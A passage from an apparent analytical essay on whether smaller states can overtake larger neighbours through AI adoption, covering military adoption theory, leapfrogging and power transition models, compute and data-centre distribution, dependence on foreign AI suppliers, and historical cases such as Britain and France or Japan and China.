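This test is the most relevant evidence in the book for smaller states, but it covers only one part of the argument, whether skills are associated with adoption. A country could computerise thoroughly without gaining on a larger neighbour that was doing the same. Such comparisons also have to separate the effect of skills from that of wealth, because rich countries can afford both engineers and computers.

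### Money and organisational change in armed forces

Armed forces also differ in how well they use what they can buy. The political scientist Michael Horowitz attributes this to adoption capacity, the money and organisational flexibility a force needs to put an innovation to use. He applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018).

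The financial requirement depends on the cost of each unit of equipment and on whether civilian industry already makes the technology. Aircraft carriers cost so much that only rich and powerful countries have them. The organisational requirement depends on how much the innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main job, or lowers the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

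The history of the aircraft carrier shows why Horowitz needs both variables. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918. But the navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and its leaders wanted carriers mainly to launch aircraft to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed, so money was not enough either.

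Horowitz thinks AI will particularly attract countries with plenty of capital and few people. Australia, Canada and many European countries often struggle to recruit soldiers, and machines could do some of the work. Israel is his classic example, and he says Singapore is at the cutting edge of AI investment. He cites Mick Ryan, an Australian general, who argued that AI combined with robotics could help countries make up for a small population.

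A country short of soldiers has a good reason to buy machines, but this does not by itself give it an advantage, because a larger neighbour may be able to buy more of them. Horowitz notes that AI could bring quantity back into warfare, with swarms of cheap robots overwhelming a few expensive aircraft or ships. A small, rich state would gain from this only if it could outspend its neighbour on robots or use them better.

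To use AI better, armed forces would have to make changes of a kind they resist. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video with AI, was easy to accept because it threatened nobody's career. The American military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously, and Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance. If every force adopts the easy applications, none gains much of an advantage from them. The balance between two neighbours is more likely to shift when one reorganises around the new technology and the other will not.

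A small force is not necessarily more flexible than a large one. In Horowitz's account, the forces most open to change are young, spend heavily on research and take a broad view of their task, and many small forces meet none of these conditions. He also cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army after independence, which illustrates how armed forces copy the way stronger ones are organised and equipped even when it does not suit them. A small air force might buy a few advanced fighters for the same reason, when cheap drones would serve it better.

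Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as recognising images. He thought AI with strong civilian uses would spread quickly between countries and leave little benefit from being first. Organisation would then explain more of the difference between neighbours, since both could buy similar systems.

### How experience can hold a leader back

Like the Royal Navy's admirals, firms in a leading country may have good reasons to stay with what they know. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) model a country that loses its lead because of its success, even though each of its firms makes a sensible decision.

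In the model, two countries with equal numbers of workers produce two kinds of goods, food and manufactures. Both countries produce food equally well, and their farming methods never improve. Manufacturing improves with experience, and what one firm learns soon benefits every other firm in the same country but not firms abroad. One country starts ahead in manufacturing, specialises in it and keeps getting better at it. Its wages are higher, and normal progress reinforces its lead.

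Then a new technology arrives. It will eventually be better than the old one, but beginners are less productive with it than experienced workers are with the old methods. Call the leader's productivity with the old technology *A*₁ and a beginner's productivity with the new one *A*₂. The leading country's firms have no reason to switch as long as

*A*₂ < *A*₁

The lagging country pays wages of *w*\* while the leader pays *w*, and its firms can profitably take up the new technology if

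*A*₂ / *A*₁ > *w*\* / *w*

In the model, the wage gap depends on demand. If people spend three quarters of their money on manufactures and a quarter on food, workers in the leading country earn three times as much as those in the lagging one, for example 3 a day against 1. If an experienced worker in the leading country makes 100 units a day with the old technology, and a beginner in either country makes 40 with the new one, a unit costs the leader 0.03 in wages with the old technology and would cost it 0.075 with the new. The lagging country can make a unit with the new technology for 0.025, so it enters the market, gains experience and improves quickly, while the leader has little left to learn about its old methods. If the new technology is good enough, the lagging country overtakes the leader and its wages rise. A later technology may then let another country overtake it.

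Firms in the leading country don't switch to the new technology early, even if they foresee the consequences, because a firm that switched first would pay for the early mistakes and all its domestic competitors would learn from them. A well-informed government could do better by subsidising the technology before it became profitable.

Brezis and colleagues say that leapfrogging needs several conditions at once. The wage gap must be large, experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one, and the new technology must look unproductive to experienced producers at first but eventually bring large gains. Their example is the Netherlands, which led in shipping, banking and trade in the eighteenth century and showed little interest in cotton spinning, while the somewhat poorer English took it up. They also thought that Japan might be overtaking the United States. Ding uses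 the same challenge to show what happens without wide adoption.

This mechanism favours poorer states, which are not always the smaller ones. A small, rich state beside a large, poor neighbour corresponds to the model's leader and could be overtaken. The model assumes that the countries have equal workforces. Without that assumption, size helps the larger country because experience accumulates with output. At equal productivity, a country with six times as many workers in an industry gains experience six times as fast.

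So far, AI also fits the conditions poorly. Low wages give a country less of an advantage when the main costs are chips and electricity, and existing skills still seem useful. *Who is using AI to code* (2026), a study of more than 30 million code changes by some 160,000 software developers, found that AI seemed to benefit experienced developers most. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), a paper published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, warns that poorer countries may benefit less. They have fewer of the knowledge-intensive services where most of the gains occur, and weaker skills and digital networks.

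A version of the model for cities is more encouraging for small states. Brezis and Krugman (1993), in *Technology and the Life Cycle of Cities*, argue that upstart cities often overtake leading ones during major technological change, because producers in established centres prefer the methods they know. High rents and congestion can have the same effect between cities that high wages have between countries, and Brezis and colleagues suggest that leadership could change faster among cities than among countries. A city-sized economy can therefore be large enough to lead in a new technology. But a growing city can draw workers from the rest of its country, while a small state has to admit them from abroad.

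A smaller state's lead might not last, either. *Leapfrogging cycles in international competition* (2015) presents a model in which know-how also spreads between countries. If it spreads efficiently enough, leadership can alternate between two countries without any outside shock.

### What small size changes

If Ding is right, small states can gain from a technology without inventing it. They can buy computers or AI services from abroad and compete on how well their firms use them. Wei and Solingen add that relying on foreign platforms and standards could create bottlenecks, a complication that Ding's focus on domestic institutions leaves out. A small state that ran its banks, hospitals and ministries on rented AI would be more productive, but its supplier could also do it more harm by withholding the service.

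A small state may also find it easier to train enough people, because it needs fewer engineers in total and a few universities can change what a large share of its students learn. Keeping those engineers is difficult. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) describes emigration as another obstacle to AI development in low- and middle-income countries, and a larger neighbour with bigger firms is an obvious destination. Rich small states can recruit abroad instead. Ding recommends that the United States do the same, and says it would harm itself by shutting out Chinese students who add to its pool of AI engineers.

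The usual argument for small states is political. They have short chains of command and fewer regions, agencies and industries that can block a change. This could matter a great deal, because wide adoption creates losers who will resist it. For this reason, Drezner complains that Ding's account is "devoid of politics", with no choices or trade-offs. Wei and Solingen give the example of American efforts under President Trump to block renewable energy, a field they think might produce general-purpose technologies. A small state with a cohesive government might avoid such fights, or at least settle them sooner.

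Ding replies that the benefits of wide adoption go to many scattered firms and workers, who have little reason to lobby for it, while support for one leading industry has a few obvious winners with good reason to lobby. A small economy often depends on a handful of large employers, and one of them may have more influence over its government than any single firm has in a large country. A short chain of command also lets a government impose a bad plan as quickly as a good one, and it could even be a handicap if Ding is right that decentralised systems train engineers best.

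Small states may have more of an advantage in military adoption than in economic adoption. In Horowitz's theory, the main obstacle for an armed force is resistance within the organisation. Because the force has one commander, a determined government may overcome that resistance more easily when the force is small. An economy has thousands of firms that must each work out how to use AI, so government orders help much less.

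It can also be hard to tell which country has adopted more. Victor Seow, a historian of technology who also reviewed Ding's book, asked what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measures. He wrote that systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven in practice, and that people tend to overstate what they achieve. A small state might rank high for AI use only because many people are trying it out, with little change in how its firms work.

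### Years instead of decades

Ding's evidence differs most from a rapid AI transition in its timescale. In his account, a technology affects productivity only after a "protracted gestation period". Drezner points out that changes in power would then begin decades before anyone could see them, which is longer than politicians plan for. Ding replied that governments do sometimes invest for the long term, citing the training for scientists and engineers in the United States' CHIPS and Science Act. He added that his theory can at least help governments avoid harmful policies.

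Past changes of leadership were also small compared with the differences in size between many neighbours. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, reprinted by Brezis and colleagues, show American output per person rising from 79 per cent of Britain's in 1870 to 153 per cent in 1950, roughly doubling in relative terms over 80 years that included two world wars. A smaller state that started level with its neighbour in output per person and made the same relative gain would pass it in total output only if the neighbour had less than about twice its population. On Beckley's proxy, it could pass a neighbour with nearly four times its population, but it would still need the 80 years.

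Faster growth could change this by making small differences in adoption speed matter more. Suppose that two neighbours get the same AI in the same year, and that each starts growing faster once it has adopted the technology throughout its economy. If the smaller state takes ten years to do this and the larger takes fifteen, the smaller one grows faster than its neighbour for five years. If it grows at 5 per cent a year in that time while its neighbour grows at 2 per cent, it could overtake only a neighbour less than 16 per cent larger than itself, but if it grows at 30 per cent, it could overtake one more than three times its size.

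In this case good institutions give a state an early start. They would have to exist already, though, because an engineering degree takes three or four years, and a smaller state growing at 30 per cent could pass a neighbour twice its size sooner than that. A neighbour that discovered its shortage of engineers when the transition began could not train new ones in time. It could retrain people with related skills, which gives an advantage to countries with a broad technical workforce.

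Drezner's other main objection is that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology until it has spread, so the theory is better at explaining the past than at guiding policy. Ding answered that researchers have developed ways to spot one earlier. Sergio Petralia, for example, counts how many classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. The objection is weaker for AI than for most candidates, since people already use AI in many kinds of work. There is still no proof that its use will raise productivity across whole economies, and the World Bank expects the long-term gains to depend on skills, new ways of organising work and further inventions.

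AI could also weaken the link between engineers and adoption that Ding's theory depends on. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers quickly and might come to spread mainly by copying itself. Unlike a steam engine, an AI system might fit itself to each workplace and teach the staff to use it. A country with few engineers could then adopt AI almost as fast as one with many, and a smaller state would lose much of its head start from better training.

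## The case that size still decides

On this view, an early start or better institutions can put a smaller state ahead of a larger neighbour for a time. Once both use AI equally well, the larger should be ahead again, because it has more of everything else.

The best-known version of this argument is power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski first set out in a 1958 textbook. Organski's *Power Transition*, a later encyclopedia article, divides a country's rise into three stages. In the first, a farming country with a weak government has only potential power. In the second, it industrialises, its output and population grow quickly, its government becomes more efficient, and its power increases. In the third, the country is fully industrial and grows more slowly, so countries that industrialised later close the gap.

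Organski compared this to a race in which one runner after another goes into a brief sprint. England industrialised first, and its lead shrank as larger countries followed. A country's gain in power depends on its size as well as on how fast it industrialises. Organski therefore thought that India, though still poor, would become one of the most powerful countries if it industrialised fully.

The larger country can lead in total output without fully catching up in output per person. In the invented pair with 10 million and 60 million people, the larger neighbour would be ahead if it learned to produce a fifth as much per person as the smaller state.

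Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, point out that Organski predicted China's rise as early as 1958. One correct forecast is weak evidence for the theory, which gives no date by which a populous country will industrialise. A smaller state could stay ahead for generations while its larger neighbour failed to industrialise.

Organski wrote about the world's leading powers. Douglas Lemke later argued that each region has its own dominant, great and small powers, according to WordDisk's *Power Transition Theory*, an online encyclopedia entry. With that extension, the theory can also cover neighbours that are not world powers. Later versions also put less weight on size. *Power Transitions* (Tammen, Kugler and colleagues, 2000) counts productivity and political capacity, meaning a state's coherence and stability, as resources alongside population.

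AI could undermine Organski's reason for treating population as a source of power. In his theory, a large population matters mainly because people work and their government can mobilise them. If machines did the work, the case for size would need a different basis, such as the size of the economy that pays for the machines. Organski himself expected automation to give industrial countries a further burst of power and perhaps prolong their lead, though he thought it would eventually destroy the nation-state.

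### When larger economies grow faster

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* contains a simple model of this kind:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's output when fast growth begins, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant that sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy five times as large as another grows five times as fast, and both grow faster as they get larger. The formula gives infinite output when *t* reaches 1 / (*k* *Y*₀), so it can describe only the period before physical limits constrain growth.

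Research favours the larger country, because an invention costs the same whether a country uses it in ten factories or a thousand. Extra machines alone would not raise a country's percentage growth rate, since twice as many robots build twice as many new robots. If growth came mainly from machines copying themselves, as in Shulman's estimates, two neighbours of different sizes could grow equally fast.

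If two neighbours have outputs of 5 and 1, and *k* is 0.3 a year (an invented value), the larger economy starts growing at 150 per cent a year and the smaller at 30 per cent. If both start at the same time, after six months the larger reaches 20 and the smaller just under 1.2.

Now suppose the larger neighbour waits and, for simplicity, doesn't grow in the meantime. The smaller economy reaches the neighbour's size of 5 when 1 − 0.3*t* has fallen to 0.2, which takes about 2.7 years. If the neighbour waits longer than that, the smaller state passes it and then also grows faster.

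| Larger neighbour's delay | Outputs when it starts (smaller, larger) | Outputs about ten weeks later (smaller, larger) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 5 | 1.1 and 7.1 |
| 2 years | 2.5 and 5 | 2.9 and 7.1 |
| 2.7 years | 5 and 5 | 7.1 and 7.1 |
| 3 years | 10 and 5 | 25 and 7.1 |

In this model, the smaller state can overtake its neighbour only before the neighbour starts. A two-year head start reduces the neighbour's advantage from five times the smaller state's output to twice. But six months after the neighbour starts, its output is 20 and the smaller state's is 4, so the ratio is five again. Under the steady growth assumed in the head-start formula, the smaller state would have kept its gain.

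The model is more favourable to small states in another way, because the head start they need hardly depends on the neighbour's size. A small state needs 3 years to overtake a neighbour ten times larger and 3.3 years to overtake one a hundred times larger, because by then its own growth has become explosive. The head start depends much more on *k*. If *k* were 0.05, so that the smaller state began by growing at 5 per cent a year, it would need a 16-year head start to pass a neighbour five times its size.

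Nobody has measured *k* for an economy with AGI, and Davidson calls the essay speculative. Today's small rich countries do not generally grow more slowly than large ones. One likely reason is that small countries trade, which the simplest form of the model leaves out.

### Small states inside large blocs

Davidson accounts for trade by comparing the output of whole trading blocs, because when two countries trade extensively, the inputs to growth come from both. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc can be sure of outgrowing everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have.

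A small state can therefore grow as fast as a very large economy. Belgium and France are in the same bloc, so they grow at the same rate in the model, and France stays ahead unless Belgium gains in some other way, such as by adopting AI faster. For two neighbours in different blocs, the result depends mostly on which bloc is larger.

Suppose that two blocs with outputs of 60 and 40 don't trade with each other. The smaller state, with an output of 1, belongs to the larger bloc, and its neighbour, with an output of 5, belongs to the other. If each state keeps a constant share of its bloc's output, the smaller state catches up when its bloc has grown thirteenfold and the other bloc 2.6-fold. It can overtake its neighbour without a head start because it belongs to the larger bloc.

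Membership matters far more to the small state than to the bloc. If the small state left, the bloc's output would fall from 60 to 59, while the small state would have only its own output of 1 to drive its growth. The larger members can use this to demand a greater share of the gains, which would shrink the small state's share of the bloc's output.

A small state's coalition partners might also shut it out later. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Any 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology, or commitments enforced by AI systems, could hold a bloc together. He was considering coalitions led by a great power, but a small member should worry most, because the others would lose little by dropping it.

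### Compute, power, money and land

Machines need chips, electricity, money and land, whether growth depends on a state or a bloc. At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres could draw 29.6 gigawatts (GW), about as much as New York State at peak demand, according to La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos*, a newspaper article about Stanford University's AI Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts their computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

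American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These figures are by owner, and American firms often build abroad. By location, the United States has about 75 per cent, China 14 to 15 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*.

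Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute depend on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts it at about 11 per cent by electrical power but only about 5 per cent by calculating capacity, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The number of data centres is an even less reliable measure. La Nación lists 523 in Britain and 449 in China, although China has far more compute.

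Most states have hardly any AI computing capacity. Researchers at Oxford University found 132 clusters of cloud data centres with AI chips, in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Just 24 of those countries had hardware suitable for training AI models, while the other nine could only run them.

Compute is very unequally distributed, but economic size doesn't explain the distribution well. Europe has about a quarter of world output and a twentieth of the compute. A rich small state that made compute a priority could have more of it than a larger neighbour that did not.

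Electricity is harder to arrange. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the returns on data centres and finds that they depend more on how quickly a site gets power than on energy prices or tax incentives. This favours governments that can approve power plants and power lines quickly, as some small states can. Many American communities now oppose data centres, according to the Associated Press's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, though in November 2026 the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for energy projects.

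Small states tend to have small power grids. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that a 5 GW campus planned in the United Arab Emirates could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The same load would be about 1 per cent of average demand in the United States.

A rich state can afford at least one large AI campus. The first gigawatt of the Emirati campus will cost 30 billion dollars, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At that price, 5 GW would cost 150 billion dollars. The invented small state, with an output of 800 billion dollars, would have to spend nearly 4 per cent of its output each year for five years. By comparison, American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks was 1.4 per cent of output in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

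Keeping a share of world compute costs more than buying it once. According to Epoch AI, worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching a trillion dollars a year, more than the invented small state's whole output. Europe 2031 puts growth in world compute at about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a state that stopped buying would lose more than half its share within a year.

The data centres themselves need little land. The original plan for the Emirati campus covered 26 square kilometres, less than 4 per cent of Singapore's area. Land becomes scarce only when a state has to generate all the power at home, or wants to grow a thousandfold as Shulman imagined.

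### The Gulf's data centres

The Emirates have gone further than almost any other small state in turning money and energy into compute. Construction of Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, began in 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. By August 2026 the builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026).

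Europe 2031 projects that the world will have about 370 GW of AI compute by 2031. If the Emirates finished all 5 GW by then, they would have a little over 1 per cent of it, with little more than 0.1 per cent of the world's people. France, with about six times the Emirates' population, would have nearly 8 GW if it and its neighbours build most of what companies and governments have announced.

Saudi Arabia is a better test of the argument about size, because it borders the Emirates and has about three times as many people. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, is aiming for more than 6 GW by 2034, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). If both countries carry out their plans, they will have roughly equal compute despite the difference in population. The plans are weak evidence, though, because Humain's latest project with the chip company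 Nvidia is for 84 MW, and Saudi Arabia could raise its target if the Emirates pulled ahead.

A small territory also offers few places to put such valuable machines. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Reuters, citing people familiar with the project, reported that the Emirates would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites, some possibly underground or inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, replied that work was progressing as planned.

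### Dependence on a foreign supplier

Even a state with ample compute may lack the AI models to run on it. The companies that develop the most advanced models are in the United States and China. Anton Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that every other country risks permanent dependence or irrelevance, however well its economy is doing today.

Leicht's argument starts with access to the best models, which American developers have reasons to restrict. Foreigners might misuse the models or use their answers to train rivals, and there may not be enough compute to serve everyone. When Anthropic gave a short list of users access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the list included no firm or government outside the United States. Anthropic wanted to extend access, but the US government intervened, citing security and scarce compute. By late May, a few American firms had had access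 to the best model for two months.

If output doubled every year, a two-month delay would leave a state's output about 11 per cent lower than it would otherwise be. Leicht adds that in some contests no fixed level of AI is good enough. A bank that trades against better AI, or a ministry that defends its network against it, can lose even if its own system would have been excellent a year earlier.

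Adopting AI widely doesn't solve this problem. Leicht wants countries to adopt it quickly, but he thinks they need secure access first, because the AI they adopt belongs to someone else. Avoiding AI doesn't protect them either, since foreign firms with better AI can still undercut their exporters and criminals can still use it against them.

He thinks trying to build a national substitute would be worse. A government that forced its firms to use inferior domestic AI would raise their costs and then have to protect them. Taiwan and South Korea sheltered young industries and later returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, whereas a country that shut out frontier AI would probably be growing more slowly.

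Even a whole continent may find self-sufficiency in AI too expensive. The Center for European Policy Analysis estimated that having its own cloud computing and AI would cost Europe close to 600 billion dollars over ten years, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) found that European AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones, and concluded that Europe risked having to choose between depending deeply on foreign systems and becoming economically and strategically marginal.

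These writers compare countries without a frontier developer to the United States or China, but in most pairs of neighbours, neither country has one. If the Netherlands and Germany both rent the same American models, their dependence limits what each can do against the United States but doesn't put either ahead of the other. Dependence changes their relative power only if the supplier treats them differently. A small state that the United States trusts could then gain on a larger neighbour that it doesn't trust, as the Emirates might on Iran. Leicht's argument applies most strongly to a small state that borders a country with frontier developers, as Vietnam borders China.

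### Renting, hosting and open models

A state can use a great deal of compute without owning it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. NDTV reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gained access to 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner.

A small state can rent compute as long as the supplier and its government allow it. In November 2026 the United States issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, to limit China's use of them. When compute is scarce, its owners also decide whom to serve first. An American developer can ask an American court to enforce its contract, but a small state has no such protection if Washington orders the supplier to cut off access.

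Leicht suggests that countries make themselves harder to cut off by hosting data centres. They could offer American companies sites, electricity and money in return for guaranteed access to the models that run there. If Washington then broke the agreement, it would lose working compute that its companies had already paid for. A host also has legal jurisdiction over the machines, which the OECD lists among the reasons for having compute at home.

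The Emirates made such a bargain, agreeing to cut their AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for advanced American chips. They effectively had to choose a bloc, as one would expect from the model with trading blocs.

The bargain protects finished data centres better than planned ones. On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, and said he would stop one planned in Finland. Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that Trump gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. If he carried out the threat, a host country could keep its existing data centres, but its share of world compute would soon shrink.

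The National suggests that the threat could speed up home-grown AI in the Gulf. Local firms might win some business, but they would still need imported chips. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that helps governments run AI on their own premises, remains committed to Nvidia. Its chief executive says the Gulf could become a valued partner in the world's technology industry and doesn't need to recreate it.

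Open models give small states another way to avoid dependence, since anyone can download one and run it without the developer's permission. Some are also cheap to run. Stanford HAI reports that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests although it is nearly 90 times smaller. Leicht doubts that open models will stay close to the best ones, because open-model developers have fallen further behind in compute and Chinese firms seem to be giving up their commitment to openness. A larger neighbour can download the same models, so they protect a small state from its supplier but give it no advantage over that neighbour.

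Competition between AI suppliers could help more. Davidson considers American AI systems that direct workers in German factories to build robots. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. If several companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. The same would apply to a small state with good factories, ports or power plants, but not to one with little to offer except demand for AI.

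### What small states can withhold

Some small states already control parts of the AI supply chain that even the largest powers need. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes machines for printing advanced chips. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan. Leicht thinks such economies can simply strengthen their existing positions, as long as frontier AI still needs what they make.

Forecasts of computing growth show how important these bottlenecks could be. *Europe 2031* expects the growth of world AI compute to slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on the supply of chipmaking machines like ASML's. It assumes the world will have only about 700 of them by then. China also faces bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia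 in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, which are a strength of South Korean firms.

A country that controls a bottleneck can lose that control when its customers find or build a substitute. TSMC began operating a plant in the United States in 2025. Davidson thinks a leading power might even accept a temporary two-thirds fall in output to become independent of foreign suppliers, since an economy that doubled every year or faster would soon recover. Today such a fall would be ruinous, so bottlenecks give more leverage before explosive growth than during it. Negele and colleagues judge that even Europe's main levers give it only limited influence.

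A small state's leverage may also work better against distant powers than against a larger neighbour. The Netherlands could damage the American and Taiwanese chip industries by withholding ASML's machines, but Germany buys few of them. Germany could retaliate, because ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for its optics.

Taiwan has the most to gain from such leverage, since China has about 60 times as many people and claims the island as its territory. Taiwan's chip industry is very unlikely to lift its total output above China's. But Taiwan can threaten to withhold chips that China and its trading partners can't replace quickly, which gives it power that output figures don't measure. Taiwan would lose much of its largest export industry if it carried out the threat, so the threat is more believable as a response to an attack than as a way to win an ordinary dispute.

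## What history shows about smaller states overtaking larger ones

History gives some support to each of the three views. Britain passed France in total output, Meiji Japan defeated Qing China, and Prussia defeated Austria, each after adopting new methods before its more populous rival. Belgium also industrialised before its large neighbours, but its economy stayed far smaller than theirs. The Dutch Republic lost its lead, and China has since passed Japan in total output.

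The ratios below are approximate because they rest on estimates that have since been revised, and the older estimates are partly guesswork. Most come from Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), which covers 20 countries at purchasing power parity. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) contains a refined version.

Small revisions can reverse a close ranking. In Maddison's earlier table, *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, France's output in 1820 was 6 per cent above Britain's, but in the 2003 edition Britain was 2 per cent ahead. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (2021), reports error margins of 5 to 15 per cent either way for Dutch output in 1750–1807 and for Japanese output from 1600 to 1846. Revisions can also move the date of an overtaking by decades. Maddison's original estimates had the United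 States passing Britain in output per person in the early twentieth century, but according to Our World in Data, later researchers argued that it was already ahead in the 1870s.

The usual source for shares of world manufacturing output is the economic historian Paul Bairoch, whose figures appear in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. Maddison complained that Bairoch's notes on national output were often cryptic and cited "personal estimates" that Bairoch never published. Maddison trusted the figures for Asia least. Another series, in Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization*, gives Britain 31.8 per cent of world manufacturing in 1870, while Bairoch gives 19.9 per cent for 1860 and 22.9 per cent for 1880.

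The table sets out the five cases in the same form. The ratios divide the smaller state's figure by the larger one's.

| Smaller and larger state | Population and output ratios at the start | What the smaller state did earlier or better | Overtook on, and time taken | How long the lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | 0.40 and 0.55 (1700) | Public borrowing, later mechanised industry | Total output, about 120 years | Until between 1950 and 1973 |
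| Japan and China | 0.10 and 0.13 (1870) | Central government, conscription, schooling | Military strength, 27 years; total output, about 90 years | In total output, until between 1973 and 2001 |
| Prussia and Austria | About 0.55 and unknown (1866) | Conscription, war planning, use of railways | Military strength, 60 years after defeat by Napoleon | Austria never recovered its position |
| Belgium and France | 0.11 and 0.13 (1820) | Coal, iron and steam engines | Output per person only, before 1820 | Until between 1950 and 1973 |
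| Dutch Republic and Britain | 0.24 and 0.34 (1600) | Shipping, trade and finance | Output per person only, by the 1540s | Until the early nineteenth century |

### Britain and France, 1700 to 1870

In 1700 France had two and a half times Britain's population and nearly twice its output. If both economies grew steadily between Maddison's benchmark years, Britain's total output matched France's around 1816 according to the 2003 edition, or around 1828 according to the earlier one. By 1870 its economy was 39 per cent larger than France's. These figures count Ireland as part of Britain; without it, Britain would have caught up later.

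Britain was already ahead in output per person. Ridolfi and Nuvolari (2021), in *L'histoire immobile?*, find that England and France performed about equally until the second half of the seventeenth century, when England began to pull away. But most of Britain's gain in total output after 1700 came from having more people. The change in the output ratio between 1700 and 1820 splits into two parts:

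1.86 (output ratio) = 1.70 (population ratio) × 1.09 (ratio of output per person)

Britain's population rose from 40 to 68 per cent of France's, while its output per person rose only from 1.37 to 1.50 times the French level. Measured in logarithms, population accounts for about 86 per cent of Britain's gain in total output relative to France. French output before 1820 is very uncertain, so this split could be wrong. But population would still account for more than half of the gain even if output per person had been equal in the two countries in 1700.

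Technology still mattered, because more people usually meant less output per person. Broadberry explains that Britain's achievement was to support a fast-growing population without becoming poorer per head. British output per person grew by only 0.44 per cent a year between the 1750s and the 1800s, compared with 0.82 per cent in the late seventeenth century, when the population was falling slightly.

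Mechanised industry explains how far Britain pulled ahead of France better than how it caught up. On Bairoch's figures, Britain made 4.3 per cent of the world's manufactures in 1800 and France made 4.2 per cent. By 1860, Britain's share was 19.9 per cent and France's was 7.9 per cent. Output per worker in British industry also rose about twice as fast in the first half of the nineteenth century as in the previous four decades.

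Other advantages helped Britain before machines could have mattered much. It had cheap coal, which heated homes and furnaces long before steam engines drove most of its mills. Parliament guaranteed the public debt, so the British government could borrow more cheaply than the French crown, which defaulted repeatedly. Britain used some of the money to pay continental allies who kept French armies occupied. It also had an empire and Atlantic trade, including in enslaved people, but so did France, whose colony of Saint-Domingue was the world's richest sugar producer.

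France then had a revolution and more than two decades of war, during which it lost Saint-Domingue and much of its sea trade. Its birth rate also began to fall unusually early, and between 1820 and 1870 its population grew at about half the British rate. Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed, but if France had been peaceful and growing fast, Britain would have taken much longer to overtake it in total output, even with the same machines.

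### Japan and China, 1868 to 1895

Japan and China are a better example of a small state beside a much larger one than Britain and France. In 1870 Japan had 34 million people and China had 358 million, and Japan's output was about an eighth of China's.

The government that took power in Japan in 1868 abolished the feudal domains in 1871, made primary schooling compulsory in 1872, and introduced conscription and a national land tax in 1873. In 1894 it went to war with China over influence in Korea and won within nine months. Japan gained Taiwan and an indemnity worth several times its government's annual budget.

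When Japan defeated China in 1895, its total output was about a fifth of China's, assuming both economies grew steadily between 1870 and 1913. Japan's output per person was about twice China's, so it would have scored about 40 per cent of China's figure on Beckley's proxy. The proxy fits the outcome better than total output does, but it still ranks China first.

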